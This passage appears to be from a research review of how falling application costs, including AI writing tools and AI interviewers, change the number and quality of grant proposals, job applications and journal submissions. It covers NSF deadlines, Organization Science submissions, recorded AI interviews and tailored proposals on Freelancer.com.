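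The likely explanation is that a deadline penalises waiting. A researcher who misses one may lose six months, so she sends what she has. Without a deadline, she loses almost nothing by spending another week on the proposal, and she can make the same choice the following week. Some proposals improve in the meantime, and some never get finished. The Geological Society reports that when NSF removed deadlines, scientists complained that the deadlines had motivated them.

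Other research supports this explanation. Fox and colleagues found several rigorous studies in which people were less likely to complete a task when it had no deadline, although the tasks were much simpler than writing a grant proposal. They also cite an analysis of NSF data in which submissions followed the pattern expected if researchers work much harder as a deadline approaches.

The researchers who stopped applying do not seem to have been mostly those with weak proposals, because average quality did not clearly rise. Reviewers' average scores rose by 9% in one earth science programme and 2% in a computer security programme. In engineering, the share of proposals in the lowest category fell from 35% to 30%. But in biology the share rated very good to excellent fell by about 7 percentage points, and in computer security the share with the lowest ratings rose from 6% to 14%. The analyses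 also found little change in applicants' gender, ethnicity or career stage. The deadline seems to have drawn in proposals of all kinds, unlike cases where making it easier to apply attracts only people with poor chances.

Fox and colleagues gave a low rating for causal evidence to all nine NSF analyses that compared results with and without deadlines. Most only compared the years before and after the change, and none tested for statistical significance. The American Geosciences Institute (2019) also found that proposals to the NSF's geoscience programmes fell in most years between 2010 and 2018. This gradual decline could account for part of the difference in comparisons that cover several years, though it can't explain a halving within a year.

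The causes are even harder to separate in biology. Demand for biology grants fell by half over the decade to 2020, while the success rate doubled from 18% to 36%, according to an article in *Science* quoted by the University of Houston. The biology programmes removed their deadlines in 2018, but some also stopped requiring a short preliminary proposal before the full one.

In *No-deadlines Synthetic Control and Exploratory Outcomes Analysis*, Fesler and Fox (2022) tried to estimate how many proposals the NSF's Antarctic and Arctic research programmes would have received if they had kept their deadlines. They compared each programme with a weighted average of six or seven similar programmes that had kept theirs, choosing the weights so that the average closely matched the polar programme in earlier years. After dropping deadlines, the polar programmes received 123 to 128 fewer proposals than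 these averages predicted. Fesler and Fox call the result exploratory and warn against applying it to other programmes. They chose these two programmes out of twelve after checking how well the method fitted the years before the change.

The NSF still runs calls with no deadline. In August 2026 it merged several geoscience programmes into one such call, worth 110 million dollars, according to Granted's *NSF Just Merged Atmospheric, Geospace, Earth and Ocean Science* (2026). The NSF's experience suggests that the number of applications depends only partly on how many hours it takes to apply. Many people who would benefit from applying put it off, and a tool that applies for them removes the delay as well as the work.

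### Job applications

*The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) reports that recruiters now process about 291 applications for each person hired, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. The figure comes from Ashby, which sells recruiting software. The article appeared in August 2026, but the URL of the Ashby report it links to refers to 2023. If the figure is that old, much of the rise happened before most applicants had access to AI tools.

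LinkedIn has given a much smaller figure, with applications up 30% on pre-pandemic levels as of September 2026. The two figures measure different things, so they are less inconsistent than they look. Applications per hire go up when people send more applications, but also when employers hire fewer people. If an employer receives 1,000 applications every year but hires five people instead of ten, its ratio doubles from 100 to 200.

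Two other things can raise the ratio. Walker cites Greenhouse data suggesting that 18% to 22% of advertised jobs are "ghost jobs" that employers aren't actively trying to fill. If a fifth of adverts never lead to a hire but attract as many applicants as the rest, applications per hire will be 25% higher than applications per real vacancy. Ghost jobs would explain part of the increase only if they had become more common since 2021. Jobs also take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic, according to the job site Indeed, and an advert that stays up longer gets more applications.

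The labour market is also weak. Axios reported that the United States lost 23,000 jobs in July 2026. In a weak market, more people compete for each vacancy, and each has reason to apply more widely. Suppose a jobseeker wants one job and sends a batch of applications at once. Each application costs *c* and has the same independent chance *p* of producing an offer, and a job is worth *v*. The *n*th application matters only if the other *n* − 1 fail, so it is worth *v* · *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). She keeps adding applications until the next one is worth less than it costs. The table shows how many she sends.

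| Chance of an offer from each application | Job worth 100 times the cost of applying | 200 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 32 | 45 | 77 |
| 2% | 35 | 69 | 149 |

If each application has a 10% chance of success and a job is worth 100 times the cost of applying, a job seeker sends 22 applications. She sends 29 if the cost halves, or 32 if her chance halves instead. A bad labour market can therefore increase applications as much as a large fall in the cost of applying, and the total alone doesn't show which caused the increase.

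Lower costs and lower chances of success also reinforce each other. Cutting the cost to a tenth doubles the number of applications when the chance is 10%, but more than quadruples it when the chance is 2%. At the original cost, someone whose chance fell below 1% would stop applying, because even one application wouldn't be worth sending. At a tenth of the cost, she would still send more than 200 at a chance of 1%. So when applications are cheap, some people keep applying who would once have been discouraged by a weak labour market.

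This arithmetic supports part of the "AI doom loop" that Greenhouse's chief executive describes. When everyone sends more applications for the same number of jobs, each application is less likely to succeed, which gives everyone a reason to send even more. This would happen even if employers read every application by hand.

Firms that sell recruiting software also have a commercial interest in the subject, because a surge in applications gives employers a reason to buy their products. Their counts may still be accurate, and Ashby and LinkedIn can observe applications that nobody else can. But their customers are not a random sample of employers, and a firm can choose which ratio to publish and which year to compare it with. Applications per hire have nearly tripled since early 2021, but a different starting year might give a very different multiple. Neither figure separates the effects of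 AI, one-click applications and the labour market.

To separate these, an employer or job board would need to make applying easier for some jobs but not others. The Common Application is the closest comparison of this kind, but its 12% effect might not be the same in hiring. The shared form saved students some of the work of applying but none of the fees. An automatic application tool removes nearly all the work, and applying for jobs was already free, so the effect in hiring may well be larger.

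### Papers

Journals have also reported large increases in submissions. Submissions to Elsevier, one of the largest scientific publishers, rose by about a fifth in 2025, from 3.5 million to more than 4.2 million. Submissions to Springer Nature rose by over 30%, and those to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42%. Submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or instead of publishing them in a journal, rose by 14.3%.

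These counts include papers that other journals have already rejected. A paper that three journals reject and a fourth accepts adds four submissions to the publishers' combined total, but it normally appears on arXiv only once. If the publishers' figures cover the same fields and periods as arXiv's, their faster growth may mean that authors are sending each paper to more journals as well as writing more papers. But arXiv is mostly used in physics, mathematics and computer science, while the large publishers also cover medicine and the social sciences.

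A publisher's total also grows when it launches or buys journals, just as the Common Application's total grows when colleges join. arXiv doesn't limit how many papers it accepts, so researchers have little reason to hold back a paper because they expect rejection. Its growth therefore reflects how many papers people write more than how willing they are to risk rejection.

AI conferences have grown faster still, but they were already doing so before language models could help write a paper. NeurIPS grew about 26% a year between 2014 and 2021, and ICLR grew about 48% a year between 2017 and 2025 in the data that Tang and colleagues studied. Interest in machine learning was rising throughout, and so were the rewards for publishing in it, as companies and universities competed for researchers. A rise of 20% or 30% in a year would have been ordinary for these conferences before AI made writing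 easier.

Most fields that large publishers cover have not grown like machine learning, so the publishers' recent increases are more suggestive of an effect from AI. But researchers in many fields have long had to publish to get a job or a promotion, and an increase in that pressure would also produce more papers. Like the hiring figures, the publishers' totals don't come with an estimate of how much of the increase is due to easier writing. A publisher could estimate this better by counting how many papers each author submits, just as the Common Application counts applications per student, and how many journals had already rejected each paper.

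## Who the additional applicants are, and who stays away

Submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* rose by 42%, and its editors, unusually, have studied the papers behind the rise. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined all 6,957 papers submitted since January 2021, along with 10,389 reviews, and concluded that AI is bringing the journal more papers but not better ones. But experiments with job seekers show that making it easier to apply can also attract able people who would otherwise have stayed away.

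### AI-written papers at one journal

Gartenberg and colleagues ran each paper's abstract through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. Pangram makes mistakes on individual texts, so they report only averages. It rated nearly all abstracts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as human-written, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human prose for AI prose. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI writing.

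| AI score of the abstract | Papers since ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Invited to revise, among reviewed papers with a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 23% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | 15% |

Papers that scored 15–30% did about as well as those that scored lower. Papers that scored above 30% did much worse, mainly because editors rejected more of them without sending them to reviewers. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably did not recognise the text as AI-written.

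The 3.2% in the last row may rise, because about a third of the most AI-written papers that went to review had been neither rejected nor invited to revise, compared with 6% of the least AI-written. Many of these undecided papers are probably recent and still under review. Among reviewed papers with a decision, the gap is narrower, at 15% against 23%.

These figures describe AI-written papers, not all of which are additional. The number of papers scoring below 15% fell after ChatGPT's release, so some authors who now use AI would have submitted anyway. The 42% figure compares January 2022 to November 2023 with the same months two years later. ChatGPT was already available for about half of the first period, so this is not a clean comparison of before and after its release.

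The authors who use AI most are newcomers to the field and teams based entirely at institutions in countries where English isn't the main language. Editors rejected these teams' papers without review about 32 percentage points more often than other teams' papers with the same AI scores. Fully AI-written abstracts were 27 percentage points more likely to be rejected without review than fully human-written ones, a difference that fell to 19 points after adjusting for the teams' location.

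When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the link between AI writing and rejection was no longer statistically significant. If AI made papers worse, an author's AI-written papers should be rejected more often than their other papers. The result better fits the idea that AI has encouraged more submissions from people whose papers editors tend to reject anyway. But the evidence is weak. The comparison can use only authors who submitted at least twice, and the data contain more authors (11,887) than papers, so it could easily miss a moderate effect.

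The result appears in an endnote and an online appendix. EDHEC, the French business school where Thiel teaches, published her reply, *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review* (2026). She argues that the result could have been the headline, and that if the problem lies in who uses AI heavily, recommendations to use less of it may miss the main cause. Gartenberg and colleagues had answered part of this in advance, saying that the journal receives too many AI-written papers whichever explanation is right. That is true for an editor with many papers to read, but the explanation makes a large difference to an author deciding whether to use AI.

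Thiel also objects to how the study measures writing. Its main measure, Flesch Reading Ease, rewards short sentences and common words, which she regards as an Anglo-American preference that reveals little about the strength of an argument. AI-written abstracts scored worse on this measure, but they were more specific and hedged less. Her criticism weakens the claim that AI has made the writing worse. It affects the findings on rejection less, because AI-written papers did worse even than other papers that were equally easy to read. Thiel adds that the 30–70% band must include papers whose authors did the thinking and let AI write the prose, which seems likely.

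### Schools that count publications

Some business schools count papers in certain journals when they decide on promotions, and some pay bonuses for them. Schools don't announce these rules, so Gartenberg and colleagues inferred them from past behaviour. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their papers in a list of leading journals. The list now has 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. The researchers identified 48 schools whose output in these journals rose sharply after 2005, and matched each with a school that had published about as much before then but had responded less.

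After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school grew by 0.10 papers more at the responsive schools than at the matched schools, or a little over one extra paper per school per year. None of the increase came from papers scoring below 15%. Publication incentives therefore seem to lead people to use AI to submit more.

But about 60% of the increase came from papers scoring 15–30%, which editors treat no worse than human-written ones. Only 14% came from papers scoring over 70%, and that part was no longer statistically significant without the schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. The increase across all 48 schools was also only about five papers a month, while the journal received around 120. Most of the rise in the journal's submissions must have another source, although schools outside the sample may have similar incentives.

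The journal has increased its number of deputy editors from six to eleven to cope. AI writing now also appears in over 30% of its reviews. AI-written reviews focus more on theory and less on data, but Gartenberg and colleagues found little evidence that these reviews affected whether a paper was rejected.

### When a cost keeps out able people

Abebe, Caria and Ortiz-Ospina (2021), in *The Selection of Talent*, tested what happens when an employer pays people to apply. They worked with a firm in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, that was hiring clerks. According to J-PAL's *Attracting Talented Workers by Reducing Application Costs in Ethiopia*, they randomly divided 4,689 people who phoned about the job into three groups. The first heard that the job paid 1,600 birr ($74) a month. The second heard the same and was also offered 100 birr for attending the test session that was part of the application.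 The third heard that the job paid 3,200 birr a month.

In the first group 41% applied. The payment raised this share by 11.5 percentage points and the doubled wage by 18.7. The payment also raised applicants' average score on a test of cognitive ability, and their average grades by 0.1 standard deviations. The additional applicants made up only about a fifth of the pool, so if the payment put nobody off, their grades must have been nearly half a standard deviation better than everyone else's to raise the average that much. The improvement came mainly from women, unemployed people and people with less experience.

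A costly signal works when applying is cheaper for able people. Here applying was more expensive for them, which Abebe and colleagues attribute to who was still looking for work. Able people who can afford to apply widely soon find jobs, so the able people still looking are mostly those who can't afford to.

An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 200 people start looking for work. Half are able, and half of the able and half of the rest can easily afford to apply. Of the 50 able people with money, 40 find jobs, leaving 10 still looking. In each of the other three groups of 50, only 10 find jobs, leaving 40. If only people with money apply for the next vacancy, 10 of the 50 applicants are able (20%). If the employer covers the cost and everyone still looking applies, 50 of the 130 applicants are able (38%).

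Applying for a job in Addis Ababa cost an average of 9% to 13% of a monthly wage, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, posted by the Toulouse School of Economics (2018). For the clerk's job that would be 144 to 208 birr, so the payment covered only part of the cost. Most local managers (66%) underestimated the test scores of the people the payment attracted. Caria suggests on a World Bank blog that this is why employers rarely pay people to apply.

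AI saves applicants work, but not expenses such as the fare to a test centre. The same is true of the shared college application form, which seems to have helped richer students more. AI might attract able people who lack time or who write poorly in the employer's language, but the Ethiopian experiment doesn't test this because it lowered different barriers to applying.

### When a cost removes only extra applications

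Making it harder to apply can reduce applications without keeping anyone out. *Application Costs and Congestion in Matching Markets* (Magnac and He, 2020) studied 129 people applying to seven master's programmes at the Toulouse School of Economics in 2013. An algorithm allocated places using applicants' rankings of the programmes they wanted and the programmes' rankings of applicants. Applicants submitted a list under each of three rules, knowing that the school would use one of the rules.

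With no limit on applications and no required letters, each programme received 75 applications on average. Limiting each person to four programmes cut this by 13. Requiring a motivation letter for every programme after the third cut it by 16, or about a fifth. 85% of applicants got their first choice under all three systems. Neither rule significantly harmed the matches between students and programmes, so most of the applications that disappeared were probably never likely to affect them.

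Magnac and He then used a model based on these choices to simulate other rules. A small burden on each application halved the programmes' screening work without harming the matches. A heavy burden or a very strict limit on the number of applications left more people without a place, because they couldn't apply to enough programmes.

The letter rule in Toulouse let everyone apply to three programmes without a letter, so it discouraged people from adding programmes they cared less about. In Addis Ababa, even the first application had a cost, and nobody could be considered without bearing it. AI writing would matter more in Toulouse, because a motivation letter takes far less effort now than it did in 2013. The same rule would probably discourage fewer extra applications today.

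### Cheaper job adverts

AI can also make it easier for employers to enter the market. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which an online labour market offered randomly chosen employers an AI-written first draft of their job advert. These employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but they didn't hire more people. The additional adverts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and the adverts were more generic.

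An earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), gives slightly different figures, with 20% more posts and each post 18% less likely to lead to a hire. The number of hires therefore barely changed, since 1.2 × 0.82 is 0.98. The additional posts were a sixth of the total, so if none of them had led to a hire and every other employer had behaved as before, the hiring rate would have fallen by 17%. Unserious employers could therefore explain nearly all of the fall, although vaguer adverts may also have put off the right candidates.

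Adverts in the AI group attracted 5% more applications each, and Wiles and Horton found no evidence that the applicants were worse. But job seekers spent time applying for jobs that employers were unlikely to fill. Employers who made the effort to write an advert had shown some intention of hiring, and the AI draft removed much of that effort.

This experiment is the closest of these to what AI does to applications, because it made writing easier and changed nothing else. Its result fits the model above, in which the marginal applicant has little to gain and so applies only once applying gets easier. The Ethiopian experiment had a different result because many people there stayed away for lack of money, not because they had little to gain.

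### Choosing between an AI and a human interviewer

Cheaper judging can also affect who stays in the applicant pool, and most of the evidence comes from AI interviews. In the largest experiment, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), a recruitment company received about 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines and randomly gave applicants a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed every interview and made the hiring decisions, so the AI asked questions but did not judge the answers.

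Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. Zhao and Wei report that this comparison covers the 53,660 people who had no choice of interviewer, and that the number who started work rose by 18%. Jabarian and Henkel think the AI did better because its interviews were more consistent and collected more relevant information. Professional recruiters had forecast the opposite result, according to an earlier version of their paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025).

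In the experiment, 78% of applicants given a choice of interviewer picked the AI, according to CXR's *when ai becomes a labor market actor* (2026). eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* suggests that convenience may be one reason. The experiment can't show how AI interviews affect the decision to apply, because everyone in it had already applied.

An employer can also learn something about candidates from which interviewer they choose. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi built with data from this experiment. In the model, applicants choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger.

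An employer makes worse hires if it lets candidates choose between a human and an AI interviewer and ignores which they chose. Suppose some weak candidates have a 30% chance of passing with a human and a 10% chance with an AI, and for the other weak candidates the chances are reversed. Then 20% of weak candidates pass if the employer assigns interviewers at random, but 30% pass if candidates choose the interviewer that gives them the better chance. Strong candidates gain in the same way, so the employer hires more strong and more weak candidates.

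An employer can judge candidates better by taking into account whether they chose the AI or a human. Suppose half the candidates are strong, and 85% of the strong ones choose the AI compared with 71% of the weak ones. The overall rate is 78%, as in the experiment, but the split between strong and weak is invented and could go the other way. Strong candidates then make up 54% of those who choose the AI and only 34% of those who choose a human. Choosing the AI tells the employer little because most people do it, but choosing a human counts heavily against a candidate.

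If candidates don't know that the employer uses their choice in this way, strong candidates gain and weak ones lose. If they do know, some will choose the interviewer that makes them look strong, and the choice becomes less informative. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, the employer and the strong candidates still gain slightly, while weak candidates do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

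### Why surveys give a different picture

Surveys suggest much more reluctance. Walker reports Greenhouse data in which 38% of candidates said they had walked away from a job because it included an AI interview. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions.

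These findings conflict less with the 78% than they seem to. The Pew question was about AI helping to decide, whereas in the Philippines humans made the decisions. The applicants there had already applied and were choosing between two interviews, not between an AI interview and none. Entry-level workers in the Philippines may also have different views from Americans.

The 38% also covers all of a person's past AI interviews. Someone who has faced five and had a 9% chance of abandoning each would have a 38% chance of having abandoned at least one. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of candidates a single employer will lose, which could be lower or much higher depending on the interview.

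### Who completes an AI interview

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, compared AI interviews with résumé screening for a junior software job. Two of the four authors work for micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer. The researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to two groups. One group of 8,957 went straight to a recruiter, who saw their résumés and an automated score. The other 25,536 were first invited to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Only 25% of them completed it, and the recruiter also saw a report on those who did.

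Recruiters shortlisted 35 people under each procedure for an interview with a hiring manager, who didn't know which procedure each person had gone through. Nineteen of those from the AI procedure passed, compared with 12 from résumé screening. The gap is 20 percentage points, but that is a difference of only seven people, and one this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences between the candidates makes the evidence stronger. Aka and colleagues estimate that up to 4.5 points of the gap could come from having more people to choose from.

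Their other experiment avoids the problem of dropout because the researchers randomly decided whose reports the recruiters would see only after 1,108 of 4,323 applicants had completed the AI interview. Of the candidates chosen with the help of the reports, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen from résumés and scores alone. The reports were therefore useful regardless of how the interview changed the applicant pool.

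The people who dropped out of the larger experiment looked much like those who stayed. Their résumé scores were only 1.4 points lower on a 100-point scale, and women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to drop out than men. Experience, education, gender and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. After accounting for these factors, candidates' predicted chances of passing the interview were not clearly related to dropping out.

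The two groups differed more in later job changes. After five months, 22% of those who had completed the interview reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Even among people who had failed the interview, the figure was 21%. The interview seems to have kept people who were searching harder, which is useful to an employer but isn't the same as ability. If it had mostly driven away strong candidates with other offers, the dropouts should have found new jobs more often. LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect record, and the researchers collected them for only 3,641 applicants, including those with the highest résumé scores.

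### Recording answers for nobody

Everyone in the AI procedure had to complete the same interview, so the procedure's 75% dropout rate doesn't show how much the AI itself put people off. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an interview's format from the effect of who evaluates it. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Most had to record answers to set questions with no interviewer present, and the invitation told them whether AI or people would assess the recording.

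| Next step | Applicants | Share who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 667 | 85% |
| Live video call with a person | 94 | 68% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by people | 653 | 44% |
| Recorded audio, assessed by AI | 643 | 42% |
| Recorded video, assessed by people | 598 | 39% |
| Recorded video, assessed by AI | 641 | 36% |

Telling applicants that AI would assess them reduced completion by about 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for recorded answers instead of a live call reduced completion far more, even though applicants could record their answers whenever they liked.

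The format also did little to sort good applicants from bad. Among people with a college degree, 87% confirmed their interest but only 41% completed a recorded interview, a fall of 46 points, compared with 45 for everyone. The employer therefore lost many qualified people without improving the pool on this measure. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but there was no such gap in the group that only had to click a link.

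To find out why, Avery, Ip and colleagues described the different procedures to about 600 people who said they would apply for such jobs. They thought an employer would invite more candidates to recorded interviews than to live ones, so they expected more competition. They also considered recorded interviews less fair. The first belief is reasonable. An employer has to spend staff time on every live interview, so an invitation to one is a sign that the candidate has a real chance. When an interview takes almost no staff time, an invitation is a much weaker sign of this.

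In this way, cheaper judging can reduce applications even if it is just as accurate and takes no more of the applicant's time. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a similar effect in an experiment with 4,562 job seekers. About a quarter fewer took part when told that AI would match them with employers than when told that people would, or told nothing. The paper is about how AI changes job seekers' expectations of competition, which suggests the same explanation, though people may also dislike being matched by AI.

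### Who avoids an AI judge

To see whether the right people stay away, a researcher needs to know how well they would have done. *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment that made this possible. Every participant wrote an application, then decided whether to enter it in a competition for a high payment or take a smaller, safe one. They made this decision four times, for a human evaluator, for ChatGPT, and for two combinations in which one advised the other. Only the evaluator changed between decisions, because the application was already written. The researchers had every application evaluated, including those that participants chose not to enter.

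Applications fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men when ChatGPT was the only evaluator. They also fell when a human and ChatGPT evaluated applicants together. These effects were much smaller than those of a long or recorded interview.

The decline in applications came mainly from people who had avoided competition in an earlier task. Women in this group applied least often, yet ChatGPT gave their applications the best evaluations of any group. They underestimated their chances, so people who would have done well didn't apply. Competitive men kept applying whether a human or ChatGPT evaluated them. Under human evaluation, the competitive men who applied had worse chances than those who didn't, but this pattern disappeared under ChatGPT evaluation.

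For some groups, therefore, higher confidence went with lower quality, and using AI changed which people misjudged their chances. However, the stakes were much lower than in a real job search, and ChatGPT judged the applications. The ones it judged best may not be those of the best workers.

In another field experiment, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that women were more likely to complete an application when they knew that AI would assess them. Their survey evidence suggests that these women expected human evaluators to be biased. Irlenbusch and colleagues report that the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants in this experiment. An AI evaluator may therefore attract women when they expect people to treat them unfairly, but deter them when they mainly doubt the AI or their own chances.

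## What an application reveals once AI can write it

Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com would pay about $26 more for a worker whose proposal was one standard deviation better tailored to the job. By 2024 that premium had fallen to about $15, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted good work. Galdin and Silbert take this as evidence that AI disrupted a signal employers had relied on. Other research suggests that the damage depends on whom AI helps, and in one experiment the pitches of one group of applicants probably became more informative.

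### How tailoring worked as a signal

Workers on Freelancer.com apply for a job with a bid and a short written proposal. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that an employer may get around 60 applications within a few minutes. She and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

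A language model measured how well each proposal was tailored to the job by scoring it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions were about whether the worker had engaged with the particular job, for instance by showing that they had read the details and understood the task's complexity. The other four were about general qualities, such as relevant experience and clear English. The first five counted double, and the total ran from 0 to 18. Proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from another of their own applications scored 0 on the five tailoring questions. In a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

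Galdin and Silbert measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the advert and submitting the application. Before ChatGPT this averaged a minute and a half, and more than three quarters of applications took under two minutes. The signal therefore depended on very little effort. About 30% of applications had no usable time, often because the worker seems to have reached the advert through other software, and they excluded these from their analysis of effort.

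| | Before ChatGPT's release | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the site's AI writing tool) |
| Value to employers of one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value to employers of a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Change in a worker's tailoring score when they spend twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the site's tool, −0.24 with it |
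| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | None |

The dollar values come from comparing how tailoring and price affect an applicant's chance of getting the job. Before ChatGPT, one standard deviation more tailoring helped as much as bidding $25.67 less. Afterwards, it helped as much as bidding $14.85 less. This drop understates the change, because scores now vary more widely, so a standard deviation covers more points. The value of a single point fell by almost two thirds, from about $9 to about $3.

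This comparison is between two periods that also differed in other ways. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, so employers may have read each one less carefully. But the timing suggests that AI was the cause. The effect of tailoring on hiring began to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and shrank further after Freelancer.com introduced its own writing tool in April 2023.

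The last two rows of the table suggest why employers lost interest. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers could therefore treat tailoring as a sign of effort, and so of a better worker. Time spent applying still predicts a five-star result almost as well as before, but employers can't see it and can no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the site's tool, the more tailored ones had taken slightly less time.

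Proposals haven't all become alike. Their scores are more spread out than before, so employers can still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer helps them predict who will do the job well. (Ratings exist only for the workers whom employers chose, so the data can't show how the others would have done.)

### A simulated market with no written signal

To estimate who would get the jobs if proposals revealed nothing, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability *a* and a cost *c*, the least they would accept for doing the job. They choose a bid *b* and an effort *e* to maximise

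*P*(*b*, *e*) · (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 · exp(*a*))

*P* is the chance of getting the job. The last term is the cost of effort, which workers bear whether or not they are hired. Effort costs able workers less, as with Spence's signal. A worker keeps improving the proposal until a little more effort costs as much as it adds to their expected profit. This happens when *e* / exp(*a*) equals the rise in *P* multiplied by (*b* − *c*).

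The researchers use this condition to infer ability from effort. Suppose two workers would each make a profit of $50 from a job, and another minute on the proposal would raise each worker's chance of getting it by 0.2 percentage points, so that the minute is worth 10 cents to both. If one worker stops after one minute and the other after three, then exp(*a*) must be 10 for the first and 30 for the second, so the second worker's estimated ability is higher.

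Employers in the estimated model value one additional standard deviation of ability at $52. A worker's reputation, country and speed in finding the advert together explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so without the proposal, employers know very little about a worker's ability.

Galdin and Silbert then removed the proposals and let workers compete on price alone. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers with high costs lost the most, getting 24% fewer jobs, because they could no longer show why they were worth a higher price. The average winning bid fell by 5%, from about $108 to $103. Workers' gains from the market fell by 4%, while employers' gains rose by less than 1%, because lower prices made up for weaker workers. Total surplus, both sides' combined gains, fell by 1%.

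These figures come from a simulated market with no written signal. In the real market of 2024, tailoring still had some value to employers. The simulation also holds the number of applicants fixed, although the real number per job more than doubled. Employers in the simulation have no new way to judge ability, such as the trial contracts Galdin suggests in the Tuck article, in which a worker does the first tenth of a job before the employer commits to the rest.

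The result also depends on the model's assumption that the time people spent applying reflects their ability. Someone who wrote carefully because they had few other jobs to apply for would look able. The link between effort and five-star results supports the assumption but doesn't show that the model ranks individual workers correctly.

In the actual data, the share of jobs that led to a hire was 3% lower after ChatGPT's release than before, and the rate of completed jobs was 1% lower. The market kept working, as it does in the simulation, where the main change is who gets the jobs.

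### What employers relied on instead

Cui and colleagues studied the arrival of Freelancer.com's writing tool more closely, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by the words a letter shared with the advert, giving more weight to unusual words. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare changes in letters and results between workers with and without access. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool arrived, and the comparison assumes that its effects had settled by then.

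Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using it raised tailoring by 1.31. Access also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 5.2%, but other reasonable methods don't support that estimate. In an earlier draft by Cui and colleagues, the gain in callbacks faded after two months while the gain in tailoring lasted, possibly because employers learned to discount the letters. The same draft found that the best writers' letters improved 27% less than the weakest writers'.

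After the tool arrived, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback weakened by 52%, although workers had used the tool for only about 17% of letters. The link also weakened for letters written without the tool. Workers may have used ChatGPT for some of those, but employers also couldn't tell which letters AI had written, so they had reason to trust all of them less.

The earlier draft includes a small model of this discount. A letter's quality *h* equals the worker's productivity plus some luck, plus a boost *A* if the worker has AI. If an employer sees only *h*, their best estimate of productivity is

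*μ* + *w* · (*h* − *μ* − *A* · *g*(*h*))

Here *μ* is average productivity, *w* is the weight a letter deserves given how much luck affects it, and *g*(*h*) is the chance that a letter of quality *h* came from someone with AI. Suppose *μ* is 0, *w* is a half, productivity and luck each have a standard deviation of 1, *A* is 1, and half of all workers have AI. Before AI, a worker whose letter had a quality of 2 had an estimated productivity of 1. Now there is a 68% chance that the worker had AI, so the estimate drops to 0.66, even for someone who wrote the letter unaided.

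Employers relied more on workers' records instead. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises past reviews, strengthened by 22%. In Galdin and Silbert's figures for a later period, the value of a better reputation score also rose, from $28 to $46. This favours established workers, because a newcomer has no record and can no longer make up for that with a good letter. Experienced employers reduced their reliance on tailoring more than others did, perhaps because they knew the usual applicants well enough to notice the change.

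Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall number of interviews, hires or completed jobs. They call this result preliminary, and their data end five months after the tool's launch.

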